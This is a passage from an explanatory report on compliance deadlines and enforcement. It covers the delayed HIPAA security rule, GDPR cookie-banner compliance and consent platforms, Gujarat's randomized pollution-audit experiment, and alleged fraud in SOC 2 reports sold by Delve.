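HHS had planned to finish the rule in May 2026 but moved the target to July 2027 and reclassified the work as a "long-term action". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects only some of the proposals to survive, probably the less controversial ones that reduce risk most (*HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes*, 2026). Even if HHS meets the new target and keeps the eight-month timetable, organisations would not have to comply until early 2028. Until then the existing rule applies, and encryption remains addressable.

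The target may slip again. In November 2026 HHS completed a separate update to its privacy rule, which will let patients get their records faster (Hughes, 2026, *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*). Alder calculated that the update took five years, 11 months and six days from the first proposal. At that pace, HHS would finish the security rule around the end of 2030.

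## The GDPR and the market for consent software

The EU adopted the GDPR, a privacy law, in April 2016, and it applied from 25 May 2018. Anyone with a web browser can check part of how a company complies with it, whereas most of a hospital's HIPAA paperwork stays in its files. Researchers scanned thousands of websites before and after May 2018, mostly looking at cookie banners, the notices that ask visitors for permission to track them. There is therefore good evidence about banners but little about most of the other things firms bought.

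### What the law asked for and what firms bought

A cookie is a small file that a website, or an advertising company whose code runs on the page, stores in the visitor's browser. It lets the site or company recognise the same browser later, often on other sites. Since 2009 a separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, has required consent for any cookie that a site does not strictly need.

The GDPR tightened the meaning of consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The visitor must take a clear action, so pre-ticked boxes and scrolling down the page do not count. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and the firm must be able to prove it has consent. Most regulators take these rules to mean that a banner must make refusing as easy as accepting. The GDPR also raised the maximum fine to 20 million euros or 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever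 is higher.

The duty to ask about cookies was nine years old by May 2018, and many sites had ignored it. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) cites a four-year study of the older law, which found that 49 percent of websites placed cookies before getting consent and that the share of sites breaking the law did not fall. Any changes in 2018 were the combined effect of the date, a clearer rule and much larger fines.

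Other duties created demand for other products. Firms must keep a record of how they use personal data, and data-mapping software helps them compile it by scanning databases or sending questionnaires to staff. Before starting risky uses, such as monitoring people on a large scale, they must assess the impact, and vendors sell templates for this. Some firms must also appoint a data protection officer, who advises on the law and deals with the regulator. The GDPR allows a contractor to do this job, so consultancies began to offer it as a subscription. All three products can help a firm find data it should not be keeping, but they can also produce a file that nobody uses. Outsiders cannot easily tell which has happened, because the record and the assessment stay inside the firm.

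### The rush in May 2018

*We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling, Utz and colleagues, 2018) tracked the 500 most popular websites in each EU country, 6,759 in all, from before the GDPR began to apply in May 2018 until that autumn. Although the sites had two years' notice, half of them updated their privacy policies in the last month before the deadline, and more than 60 percent had made no changes to them in 2016 or 2017. Another 118 sites updated their policies in the month after the deadline, for the first time since early 2016.

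The share of sites with a cookie notice rose from 46.1 percent in January 2018 to 62.1 percent at the end of May, then only to 63.2 percent by October. The share with a privacy policy rose from 79.6 to 84.5 percent. The average policy grew from 2,145 words in March 2016 to 3,603 in late May 2018, even though the GDPR requires this information to be concise.

Sites used an average of 3.5 outside tracking services in January, and Degeling and colleagues found no significant change after the GDPR took effect. About 150 sites stopped using trackers, and 37 began to wait for explicit consent before tracking visitors. However, 73 sites showed a cookie notice but had no privacy policy.

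The jump in May 2018, when the GDPR took effect, is clearer for rewritten policies than for new ones. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* (2024) reanalysed 3,674 of these sites and found that the share with a policy rose gradually through 2018, from 67.3 to 90.3 percent, with no comparably large jump in May.

Specialist consent software, known as consent management platforms, spread more slowly. These platforms supply the consent banner, store each visitor's answer and pass it on to advertisers. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) estimates that about 5 percent of websites used one in May 2018, rising to 30 percent by early 2021 and 42 percent in late 2023. In *Measuring the Emergence of Consent Management on the Web*, Hils, Woods and Böhme (2020) used 161 million automated page visits to track six large platforms. They found that adoption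 doubled in the year to June 2019 and again in the following year. It rose when the GDPR took effect and again when California's privacy law did, but fines and new guidance had no visible effect.

Most of the buying came after the deadline, likely in part because many sites first put up whatever was quickest. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2018 more than half of the sites with a consent platform used Cookies Consent, a free and simple tool. By 2024 its share was 6 percent, and the market had moved to fuller commercial products such as OneTrust and Cookiebot.

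### From a click to an advertiser

Many platforms follow a technical standard called the Transparency and Consent Framework. IAB Europe, a trade group for online advertising, published it in April 2018, a month before the GDPR began to apply. *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2019) describes how the first version worked.

When someone opens a recipe website that carries advertising, for example, the platform's code checks whether the browser already holds an answer from an earlier visit. If not, it shows the banner. When the visitor clicks, the platform writes a "consent string", a short code that records the time, the platform's ID, the purposes the visitor allowed (such as personalisation or measurement) and the IDs of the advertising companies that may use the data. It usually stores the string in a cookie.

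An advertising company with code on the page then asks the platform for the string through a standard function. A company that cannot run code there can receive the string in a web address. Either way, the company looks for its own number in the string and is supposed to track the visitor only if the number is there.

The list of companies is long because by default the banner covers every company registered with the framework, including those that have no dealings with the site. A company could join the list for 1,200 euros a year. In a sample of 24 sites, Degeling and colleagues found only two that had shortened the list. Platforms could also share a user's answer on one site with other sites. *The Commodification of Consent* (Woods and Böhme, 2020) describes this as turning a legal protection for users into an asset that firms can trade.

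This design can fail at several points:

- **The labels are wrong.** The site's owner usually decides which cookies are strictly necessary and so need no consent. One online marketing site had bought an elaborate consent tool and then declared all its cookies necessary, which left visitors with nothing to choose.
- **The string is wrong.** The platform may record consent before the visitor clicks, or after a refusal.
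- **The advertising code runs anyway.** The string is only a message. To enforce a refusal, the site has to hold back the advertising code until the visitor agrees, which takes more work than adding a banner.
- **The advertiser claims another legal basis.** The GDPR allows some uses of data without consent if a firm has a "legitimate interest". *One String to Rule Them All* (2026) cites two studies in which advertisers abused this provision to ignore refusals on over 70 percent of the sites sampled.

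Changing one's mind is even harder, because browsers do not let a website delete another company's cookies. This is a sensible security rule, but it means the site has to ask each company to remove its own. When Hils and colleagues opted out on forbes.com in 2020, it took at least seven clicks and 34 seconds, and the page sent 279 more requests than it did for someone who accepted.

### Banners that met the law, and refusals that counted

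In September 2019, sixteen months after the GDPR took effect, Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 popular British websites that used one of the five leading consent platforms. They set three minimal conditions: the visitor had to take a clear action to consent, refusing everything had to take no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional box could be ticked in advance. Only 11.8 percent of the sites met all three. About a third treated actions such as scrolling or visiting the page as consent, half had no button for refusing everything, and 56 percent ticked optional boxes in advance. Reading a site's descriptions of its advertising partners would have taken about 32 minutes on average.

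These sites had all installed a product meant for GDPR compliance. Four of the five platforms could produce a lawful banner, since each had at least one customer whose banner met the conditions. But the platforms also let customers choose unlawful options, such as treating scrolling as consent from visitors the platforms had already identified as European. The share of customers whose banners met the conditions ranged from 26 percent for Quantcast to 2 percent for OneTrust and zero for Crownpeak.

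Banner design affects what people choose. In an experiment by the same researchers, 40 people in the United States saw different banners during their normal browsing. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points, and 93 percent of all interactions never went past that page. The sample was small and mostly students, so the exact increase may not hold for the public.

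Four studies have used different methods to test whether sites obey the reject button. Matte and colleagues compared what visitors clicked with the string that the platform stored. Bollinger, Kubicek and colleagues, in *Automating Cookie Consent and GDPR Violation Detection* (2022), examined the cookies on 29,398 sites that used certain platforms. Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues, in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (2024), trained software to operate any banner, including those that sites had built themselves, and ran it on 97,000 sites popular in Europe. The newest study, *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026), counted requests to tracking companies.

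| Study | Sites | What it counted after a refusal | Share of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matte and colleagues | 560 using the advertising framework | A string recording full consent | 5% |
| Bollinger and colleagues | 29,398 using certain platforms | Cookies that the visitor had refused | 21.3% |
| Bouhoula and colleagues | Those of 97,000 that offered a refusal | Likely analytics or advertising cookies | 65.4% |
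| *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* | Those where the refusal went through | More tracker requests than before the choice | 62% |

The rising percentages do not show that sites became worse at obeying refusals, because the studies used different measures and the later ones covered many more kinds of banner. A site can store a correct consent string and still set the cookies, so the first measure should give a lower figure than the others. All four studies relied on software to classify what they found, and only a court could decide which cases broke the law.

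Bollinger and colleagues found that more sites, 69.7 percent, assumed consent before the visitor gave it. Across all the kinds of error they looked for, such as cookies filed under the wrong purpose, they found at least one potential violation on 94.7 percent of sites. That figure is less damning than it sounds, because a single undeclared cookie was enough to count.

The 2026 figures also show that banners have some effect on tracking. Sites with a notice sent an average of 43.4 requests to trackers before the visitor made a choice, 218.5 after the visitor accepted and 44.5 after a refusal. Refusing therefore led to about 80 percent fewer requests than accepting. The main weakness is that sites send the first 43 requests without waiting for an answer.

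### Seven years to a ruling on the framework

Because so many sites used the same framework, regulators could test its legality in one case. Belgium's data protection authority took the case because IAB Europe is based in Brussels. In February 2022 it found that the framework broke the GDPR, fined IAB Europe 250,000 euros and ordered it to submit a plan to fix the problems. IAB Europe appealed, arguing that it only wrote a standard and did not handle anyone's data.

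In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that a consent string is personal data if someone can reasonably link it to an identifier such as the address of the visitor's device. It also held that IAB Europe could share legal responsibility for the strings, because it influenced how and why its members recorded them, but was not automatically responsible for what advertisers did afterwards. In May 2025 a Brussels court annulled the Belgian decision on procedural grounds but reached much the same conclusions and upheld the fine.

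The industry had long since released a second version of the framework, and the rulings did not ban consent platforms. But for seven years after the compliance date, websites bought software built on a standard whose legality was in dispute. An early ruling would have helped them more than another year's notice.

### Changes behind the banner

Some firms did change how they handled data. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology companies used by more than 27,000 popular websites. In the week after GDPR enforcement began, sites used about 15 percent fewer of these companies for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small companies, so the market became about 17 percent more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share.

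By the end of 2018 both changes had largely disappeared, although some effect persisted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. Sites may have cut back in case regulators acted at once, then relaxed when no action came. If so, the date did change their behavior, but only while they feared enforcement.

The fall is hard to reconcile with the flat average that Degeling and colleagues found, though the two studies counted different services. Automated measurement can also mislead, because a program that never clicks "accept" detects fewer trackers on sites that wait for consent. Tracking can then appear to fall even if most human visitors accept and encounter as many trackers as before. *The Internet with Privacy Policies* (2021) shows that this effect accounts for much of an apparent long-term decline after May 2018. The effect cannot easily explain the rebound, because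 more sites were adding banners during those months.

Mert Demirer and colleagues found a larger change in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), using records from a major cloud-computing provider. After the GDPR, its European business customers stored 26 percent less data than comparable American ones and did 15 percent less processing. The study measures the volume of data, not its content, so some of the reduction may have been in harmless files. But visitors and regulators could not see this storage from outside, so the reduction is unlikely to have been symbolic compliance. Cutting storage also saves money, and deleted data cannot leak or lead to a fine.

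The evidence on security is weaker. The share of sites that encrypted connections by default rose from 59.9 percent in December 2017 to 80.2 percent in November 2018. It grew by 3.9 points between early May and June, about twice the usual monthly rate, so the deadline may have led some sites to encrypt sooner. But encryption was already spreading, and Chrome began to label unencrypted sites "not secure" that July.

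The GDPR also requires firms to report most data breaches to a regulator within 72 hours of discovering them. The UK's privacy regulator received 13,840 reports in the year to March 2019, up from 3,311 the year before. The increase almost certainly reflects more reporting rather than more breaches. Reporting matters because regulators and victims can only respond to breaches they know about, but the increase does not show that data became safer.

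### Why the banner came first

The decision rule from the first section explains much of this pattern. Any visitor, competitor or regulator can see that a banner is missing, so the chance of detection, *p*, is close to one. Checking whether a site obeys a refusal takes technical skill, and finding out what an advertising company does with data on its own servers may take a formal investigation. Firms therefore had good reason to put up the banner first.

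The private benefit, *b*, can even be negative here. A genuine reject button loses money for a website funded by advertising, because fewer visitors agree to tracking. A banner with only an "accept" button protects that revenue and still meets the visible part of the duty.

Bouhoula and colleagues' findings fit this explanation. Popular websites were more likely than others to have a notice, a reject button and a proper statement of purposes, but they were also more likely to ignore the visitor's choice. Some of this may be carelessness, since a large site often works with more outside companies and has more chances to make a mistake.

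### Fines changed the design

Consent banners improved years after the GDPR's compliance date. Dimova and colleagues used web archives to replay old pages from 11,364 sites in 30 European countries. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the share with a way to refuse rose from 2.9 percent in September 2018 to 30.7 percent in September 2024. The archives missed about half of all banners, so the trend is more reliable than the exact levels. Both shares include banners with a reject option on any of their pages, which is a lenient test.

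France provides the clearest comparison between the effects of a deadline and a fine. In January 2020 its data protection authority, the CNIL, recommended how sites should ask for consent, and gave them until March 2021 to comply. At the end of December 2021, it penalised Google and Meta because their banners made refusing harder than accepting. *Cookiescanner* (2023) puts Google's fine at 150 million euros. Google then redesigned its banner across the EU. By March 2022 reject buttons had spread to 16 percent more of the French sites, and by September to a further 22 percent. Dimova and colleagues saw no comparable rise after the recommendation or the March 2021 deadline.

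The rule and the French deadline were the same before and after the fine, so this is good evidence that sites had been waiting to see whether anyone would enforce them. But the French sample contained only 81 sites that had a banner throughout, other countries also saw a rise in 2022, and one of the study's authors works for the CNIL.

Complaints can have a similar effect without a fine. In May 2021 the Austrian privacy group noyb acted against 500 websites that used OneTrust, contacting the owners before filing formal complaints. By August, 42 percent had fixed their problems. Across countries, reject buttons were more common where the regulator had published guidance on banners (a correlation of 0.62) and somewhat more common where it had brought more cases (0.42). Denmark, where reject buttons were most common in 2024 (61 percent), had no recorded fines.

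These findings are compatible with those of Hils and colleagues, who saw no response to fines or guidance, because the two studies measured different decisions. The law taking effect led websites to buy a consent platform, and enforcement later led them to set it up properly.

The platforms did little to improve compliance. Dimova and colleagues found that sites with and without a platform improved at about the same times, and that no major platform ever moved all its customers to a compliant banner. The platforms could probably have done more, since Hils, Woods and Böhme (2021) describe how two of them shifted existing customers to the second version of the advertising framework. Regulators have mostly pursued the websites rather than the platforms. Three companies now supply about 62 percent of the sites that use a platform, so a regulator could correct thousands of banners at once by making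 those companies remove unlawful settings.

### The plan to reduce banners

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR, the cookie rules and other laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the package was presented as saving businesses 5 billion euros by 2029. The Commission proposed that banners let visitors refuse with a single click and that sites not ask again for six months after a refusal. It also proposed that people set their preferences once in the browser, which would signal those preferences to every site, and that sites be required to obey them (Article 88b).

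The browser signal would have removed much of the need for banners and part of the market for consent software. *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) describes intensive lobbying against the signal. In June 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, deleted the article on the signal from its draft. Nineteen digital rights groups asked for the article's return in September (Rijo, 2026, *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*). Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies* reports that the groups consider it the only real simplification in the package.

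The position the Council agreed on 21 October leaves out the signal and would instead widen the list of cookies that need no consent. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, these include cookies for providing a service, measuring a site's audience and keeping the user's device secure. A site that only counts its visitors might not need a banner, but one that sells targeted advertising still would. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), and the final law could still include the signal.

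Dimova and colleagues favour the signal because every site would receive the same request in the same form, which would end disputes about button design and make breaches easier to detect. But it would not make sites comply. Some US states already require websites to honour a similar signal, and *One String to Rule Them All* cites a study in which only 15 percent of publishers correctly recorded the opt-out in the advertising industry's newer consent string.

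## Auditors paid by those they audit: pollution in Gujarat and SOC 2 security reports

Outsiders can test a cookie banner with a browser, but they cannot see most safety measures. Laws and customers therefore often rely on a third-party audit, and the audited firm usually chooses and pays the auditor. To find out how much this arrangement distorts audits, researchers have to check the auditor's findings independently, which is seldom possible. In a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers did this by measuring factory pollution a second time. Nobody seems to have done the same for SOC 2 reports, which software companies buy to show customers that their data are safe. That market has the same conflict of interest, and one of its fast-growing sellers has faced accusations of fraud since December 2025.

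### Why an auditor may be lenient

An auditor who reports bad results may lose the client to a more lenient competitor, and a reputation for leniency may attract new clients. An auditor who invents results also avoids the cost of checking, and can therefore charge less. Honest auditors then have to cut corners or lose business.

A rule like the one in the first section describes the auditor's choice. Let *m* be the extra cost of doing the audit properly, *v* the future business an auditor loses by reporting bad results, *q* the chance that somebody exposes a false report, and *L* what the auditor loses if that happens. An auditor who counts nothing but money tells the truth when

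*m* + *v* < *qL*

The fee is not in the formula because the auditor collects it whether or not the report is honest. Higher fees alone therefore give an auditor little reason to be honest, though they raise *L* a little if the auditor can lose its licence for a false report. The rush before a shared compliance date could worsen the problem by raising *m*.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court created the state's audit system in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Plants likely to pollute heavily must hire an auditor each year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, takes samples of wastewater and chimney gases, and files a report with the state regulator by 15 February. A plant with no report on file risks being closed and losing its water and electricity.

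The court also included safeguards. Each audit team needs four people with suitable degrees and must renew its certification every two years. A team can audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm can keep the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator can strike off an auditor who files a false report.

Hardly anyone trusted the audit results. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (480 dollars) for an audit, and auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors could not have been taking all the samples. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and mostly gave them only a cursory review.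 Industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator did not act on them.

### The experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The experiment covered the audits for 2009 and 2010.

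The new system had four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- **Pay.** A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- **Backchecks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' plant readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
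- **A bonus for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Random assignment lowers *v* in the inequality above, because a plant can't punish its auditor by hiring another. Backchecks raise *q*, and the bonus raises *L*. The flat fee mainly ensures that an auditor can afford to do the work.

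Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also took backcheck readings at some of the plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with an independent measurement in both groups. They did not pass these readings on to the regulator or use them to set anyone's pay.

### False readings and real pollution

Auditors under the old system reported far too many readings just under the legal limit. For fine particles from boiler chimneys, 73 percent of their readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with only 19 percent of backcheck readings. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants were over the limit; in the backchecks, 59 percent were. If plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply, the backcheck readings would have clustered just below the limit too.

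| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |

(The first row is the share within the limit according to auditors minus the share according to backchecks, after statistical adjustment.)

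The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, though the second and third rows show that some continued. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms were about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one. The result therefore cannot be explained by better auditors joining the new system.

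The Gujarat results are also evidence against the more pessimistic theory, held by some psychologists, that auditors who are deeply involved with a client cannot be impartial even when they try. The same firms became much more truthful when their incentives changed, and the price of the old audits suggests that many of the false readings were made up rather than the result of unconscious bias.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants, leaving out those that were also in a separate experiment with more frequent inspections. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, which allows a comparison across pollutants with different units.) The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The effect was clearest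 for water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while air pollution did not change significantly. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11, although they had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution and often remained over the limit. One common measure of water pollution is how much oxygen the waste uses up as it decays. At plants that discharged their wastewater directly, this averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30, with a standard deviation of 203. A fall of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 61 milligrams per litre, a large reduction that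 would still leave the average at about 130.

This pattern probably arose because the regulator mostly reserved severe penalties for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10 percent of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold. In the decision rule from the first section, a truthful audit raises *p*, the chance that the authorities find the gap, but a higher *p* matters little to a plant if the penalty *F* is small.

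Both groups faced the same law, limits and filing date, so the difference between them came from how auditors were chosen, paid and checked. The researchers didn't vary the filing date, so the experiment cannot show whether a later one would also have helped.

### Four changes tested as one package

The experiment's main limitation is that every plant under the new system got all the changes at once. The results therefore cannot show how much each change contributed, or whether a government could get most of the benefit from backchecks alone.

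The evidence on the individual parts of the new system is weaker. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, and nothing similar happened at the other plants. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, though something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors whose work had recently been backchecked also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that a recheck was possible there too.

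Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other, and the inequality suggests they are right. An auditor who depends on clients for future work may prefer to be lenient despite occasional backchecks. Random assignment removes that motive, but without backchecks a plant could still offer the auditor a bribe, or the auditor could skip sampling to save money.

The experiment also lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors. The researchers estimated that the new system cost 1,300 dollars per plant and produced benefits of 7,300 dollars, but they describe these figures as far from definitive.

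### What else predicts leniency

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, looked at a much larger market. Clothing brands and other multinational companies hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. The researchers analysed nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. Auditors reported fewer violations when:

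- the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer;
- someone on the team had audited that factory before;
- the team had less experience or less training;
- the team was all male.

The first two results fit the conflict of interest in Gujarat. The other two suggest that money is not the only cause, and that independent auditors may still miss problems because they lack skill. Audits can miss serious hazards. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan under a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows.

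Short and colleagues had no backchecks, so they could not tell whether a low count of violations reflected a lenient auditor or a safer factory. For example, a factory may have fixed its worst problems by the time an auditor returns, and suppliers who volunteer to pay for an audit may have fewer violations. Their study is better evidence about which audits to recheck than about how much each factor distorts the result.

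Duflo and colleagues cite other research finding that auditors are more lax when they face more competition, when they hope to sell the client other services, and in places where bribery is common. Credit ratings allow a cleaner comparison because two agencies can rate the same company. A 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which they also describe, compared ratings from an agency paid by the companies it rates with ratings from one paid by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

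Gujarat's audits were unreliable even though plants had to change auditors every three years. Reformers often suggest this kind of rule, and the finding on returning auditors supports it, but if a plant can choose its next auditor, that auditor also has a reason to be lenient.

### What a SOC 2 report is

A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report covers how a company that handles other firms' data, such as a cloud provider, protects those data. The company chooses which of five subjects the report covers: security, availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards, and state law allows only a licensed certified public accountant (CPA) to sign the report. Many sellers wrongly call the report a certificate. According to Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and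 what CPAs should know*, it should give as much assurance as an audit of a company's accounts.

In a Type 1 SOC 2 report, the auditor judges whether the company's controls are well designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also judges whether they worked over a period, often between three and twelve months. Suppose a company promises to close departing employees' accounts within a day. For a Type 1 report, the auditor checks that a suitable procedure exists. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also picks some people who left during the period and compares their last day with the day their accounts closed.

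The company describes its own systems and lists its controls. The auditor must design the tests, carry them out and write the conclusions. Without this separation, the report would be only the company's statement about itself.

### A deadline set by the customer

The law seldom requires a SOC 2 report. Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Audit Quality Faces New Pressure As Vendor Risk Grows* notes that there is no federal schedule of fines for going without one. The pressure to get one comes from customers. A young software company may discover that it needs a report only when a large customer asks for one, and it may lose the sale if the report takes six months.

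Sellers use this fear in their advertising. During New York's Tech Week, the compliance software company Scytale ran billboards and a truck with an illuminated screen, telling companies that a prospective customer had just asked for SOC 2 and they did not have it (Constantin 2026, *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing*).

Dozens of vendors now sell software for preparing these reports. Good software can collect evidence directly from a company's systems, which is faster and probably more reliable than asking staff for screenshots. But Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* warned in February 2026 that some vendors were promising results in weeks or even hours. An honest Type 2 report on three months of operation takes at least three months, however good the software is.

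Most vendors are not accounting firms and cannot sign the reports, so some refer customers to a network of auditors. This adds a second conflict of interest, because an auditor who displeases a vendor may lose hundreds of referrals, rather than the one fee at risk when failing an ordinary client. In the inequality, *v* is now the value of all the clients the vendor would refer.

The contracts can limit auditors' independence further. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists terms that set a fixed completion date, let the vendor sit in on the auditor's discussions with the client, or make the auditor pay for access to evidence. Some vendors sell the software and the audit as one package and set the audit fee. The profession's ethics code allows some arrangements with vendors, but auditors must decline the work if they cannot keep control of their judgement.

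### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a compliance software company founded in 2023, promised to use AI to get customers through the process in days. It joined the start-up programme Y Combinator in 2024 and raised 32 million dollars the next year. Inc. put its value at 300 million dollars.

In December 2025 hundreds of its customers received an anonymous email saying that Delve had left a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports open to the public, and that the reports were fraudulent. Three months later DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, published an analysis of the files. DeepDelver is the pseudonym of someone who claims to work for a former customer and to have investigated with people from other customers. The main allegations are that:

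- 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained the same sentence about security software, and nearly all shared the same grammatical mistakes;
- some drafts already contained the auditor's tests and final conclusions, although the customer had not yet described its systems;
- auditors signed these reports without doing independent work;
- Delve's software offered customers ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place.

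Identical wording is weak evidence by itself, because companies with similar systems can reasonably use a similar template. The identical findings are harder to explain. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type 2 reports stated that no customer had left during the period covered, so the auditor could not test whether the company deleted former customers' data. If each company independently had a 95 percent chance of losing no customers, the chance that all 259 lost none would be about 1 in 590,000.

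That calculation does not prove fraud either. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, described the leaked files as drafts, and a draft might contain standard text that the auditor is supposed to replace. The drafts cannot show whether auditors did their own tests and changed the conclusions before they signed. DeepDelver says they did not. The auditors' working papers and the final reports could settle this.

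In DeepDelver's account of being a customer, Delve cut its price from 15,000 dollars to 6,000 during the sale, included a second security standard and a 200-hour test of the customer's defences, and wanted a signature within 24 hours. The customer then adopted policies that its staff knew to be inaccurate, because correcting them would have taken a week and it wanted to close its own deals. If this account is accurate, the customer was a victim of a bad audit but had also chosen speed over accuracy.

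### Delve's denial and what followed

Delve denies the allegations. It told customers in December that the email contained "falsified claims" and that their reports were still valid. After the March post, it said that customers could choose their own auditor or use an independent firm from its network, and that other compliance companies also supply templates. "Draft templates are not the same as 'pre-filled evidence,'" the company said, according to AIChief. In a video on 3 April, the founders blamed "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor" and said the posts used fabricated claims and selected screenshots, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026).

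TechCrunch reported on 4 April, according to Observatorio Global's summary, that Delve was dropping some audit firms and offering customers free new audits. Kaushik admitted that Delve "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. That statement is consistent with poor audits, but it is not an admission that anyone invented evidence.

News reports have confirmed some of the consequences. Delve's other founder, Selin Kocalar, announced that the company and Y Combinator had parted ways. Insight Partners, which led the 2025 investment, appeared to delete posts about Delve and later restored the main one, according to TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve*. Several customers said they were moving to competitors. None of this establishes that the security reports were false, because investors and customers may leave to protect their own reputations.

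WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* mentions a class action against Delve, but no court or regulator appears to have made a public finding on whether the allegations are true.

If the reports were unreliable, the harm could extend well beyond Delve's customers. Corporate Compliance Insights writes that at least one public company reportedly cited a Delve report in SEC filings, and that some large technology companies seem to have accepted such reports from suppliers. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on the reports may be legally liable.

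### The accounting profession's response

The AICPA's main tool is peer review, in which one accounting firm examines another's work. The institute's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) states that firms in the programme must be reviewed every three years. In May 2026 the institute warned reviewers that examining a single SOC 2 file was often not enough. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* says reviewers should ask whether a firm's timetables are reasonable. If they are not, reviewers may compare about five reports and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. From June, the institute's staff planned to contact the leaders of these review teams early in the process.

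Comparing reports should usually catch crude copying, because a reviewer needs only two or three to notice that a firm's reports are nearly identical. But software can easily vary the wording, and peer reviewers, like the PCAOB's inspectors, read the auditor's files and don't test the company again.

Accounting firms also generally choose and pay their own peer reviewers, so the reviewers have the same conflict of interest as the auditors. The AICPA tries to counter this by having experts recheck some of the reviews. According to Secureframe, firms can choose to keep their results out of the AICPA's public search. Buyers may therefore be unable to find out which auditors failed their reviews.

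Auditors who sign without having done the work break professional rules, and anyone who signs without a licence breaks state law. Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, says most SOC reports are done properly. She may be right, but nobody can reliably estimate the error rate without something like Gujarat's backchecks.

### What a backcheck for security would take

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | SOC 2 |
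|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The audited company, often from a vendor's network |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund, at a fixed rate | The audited company, sometimes through a vendor's package |
| Who rechecks | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Another accounting firm, every three years, from the files |
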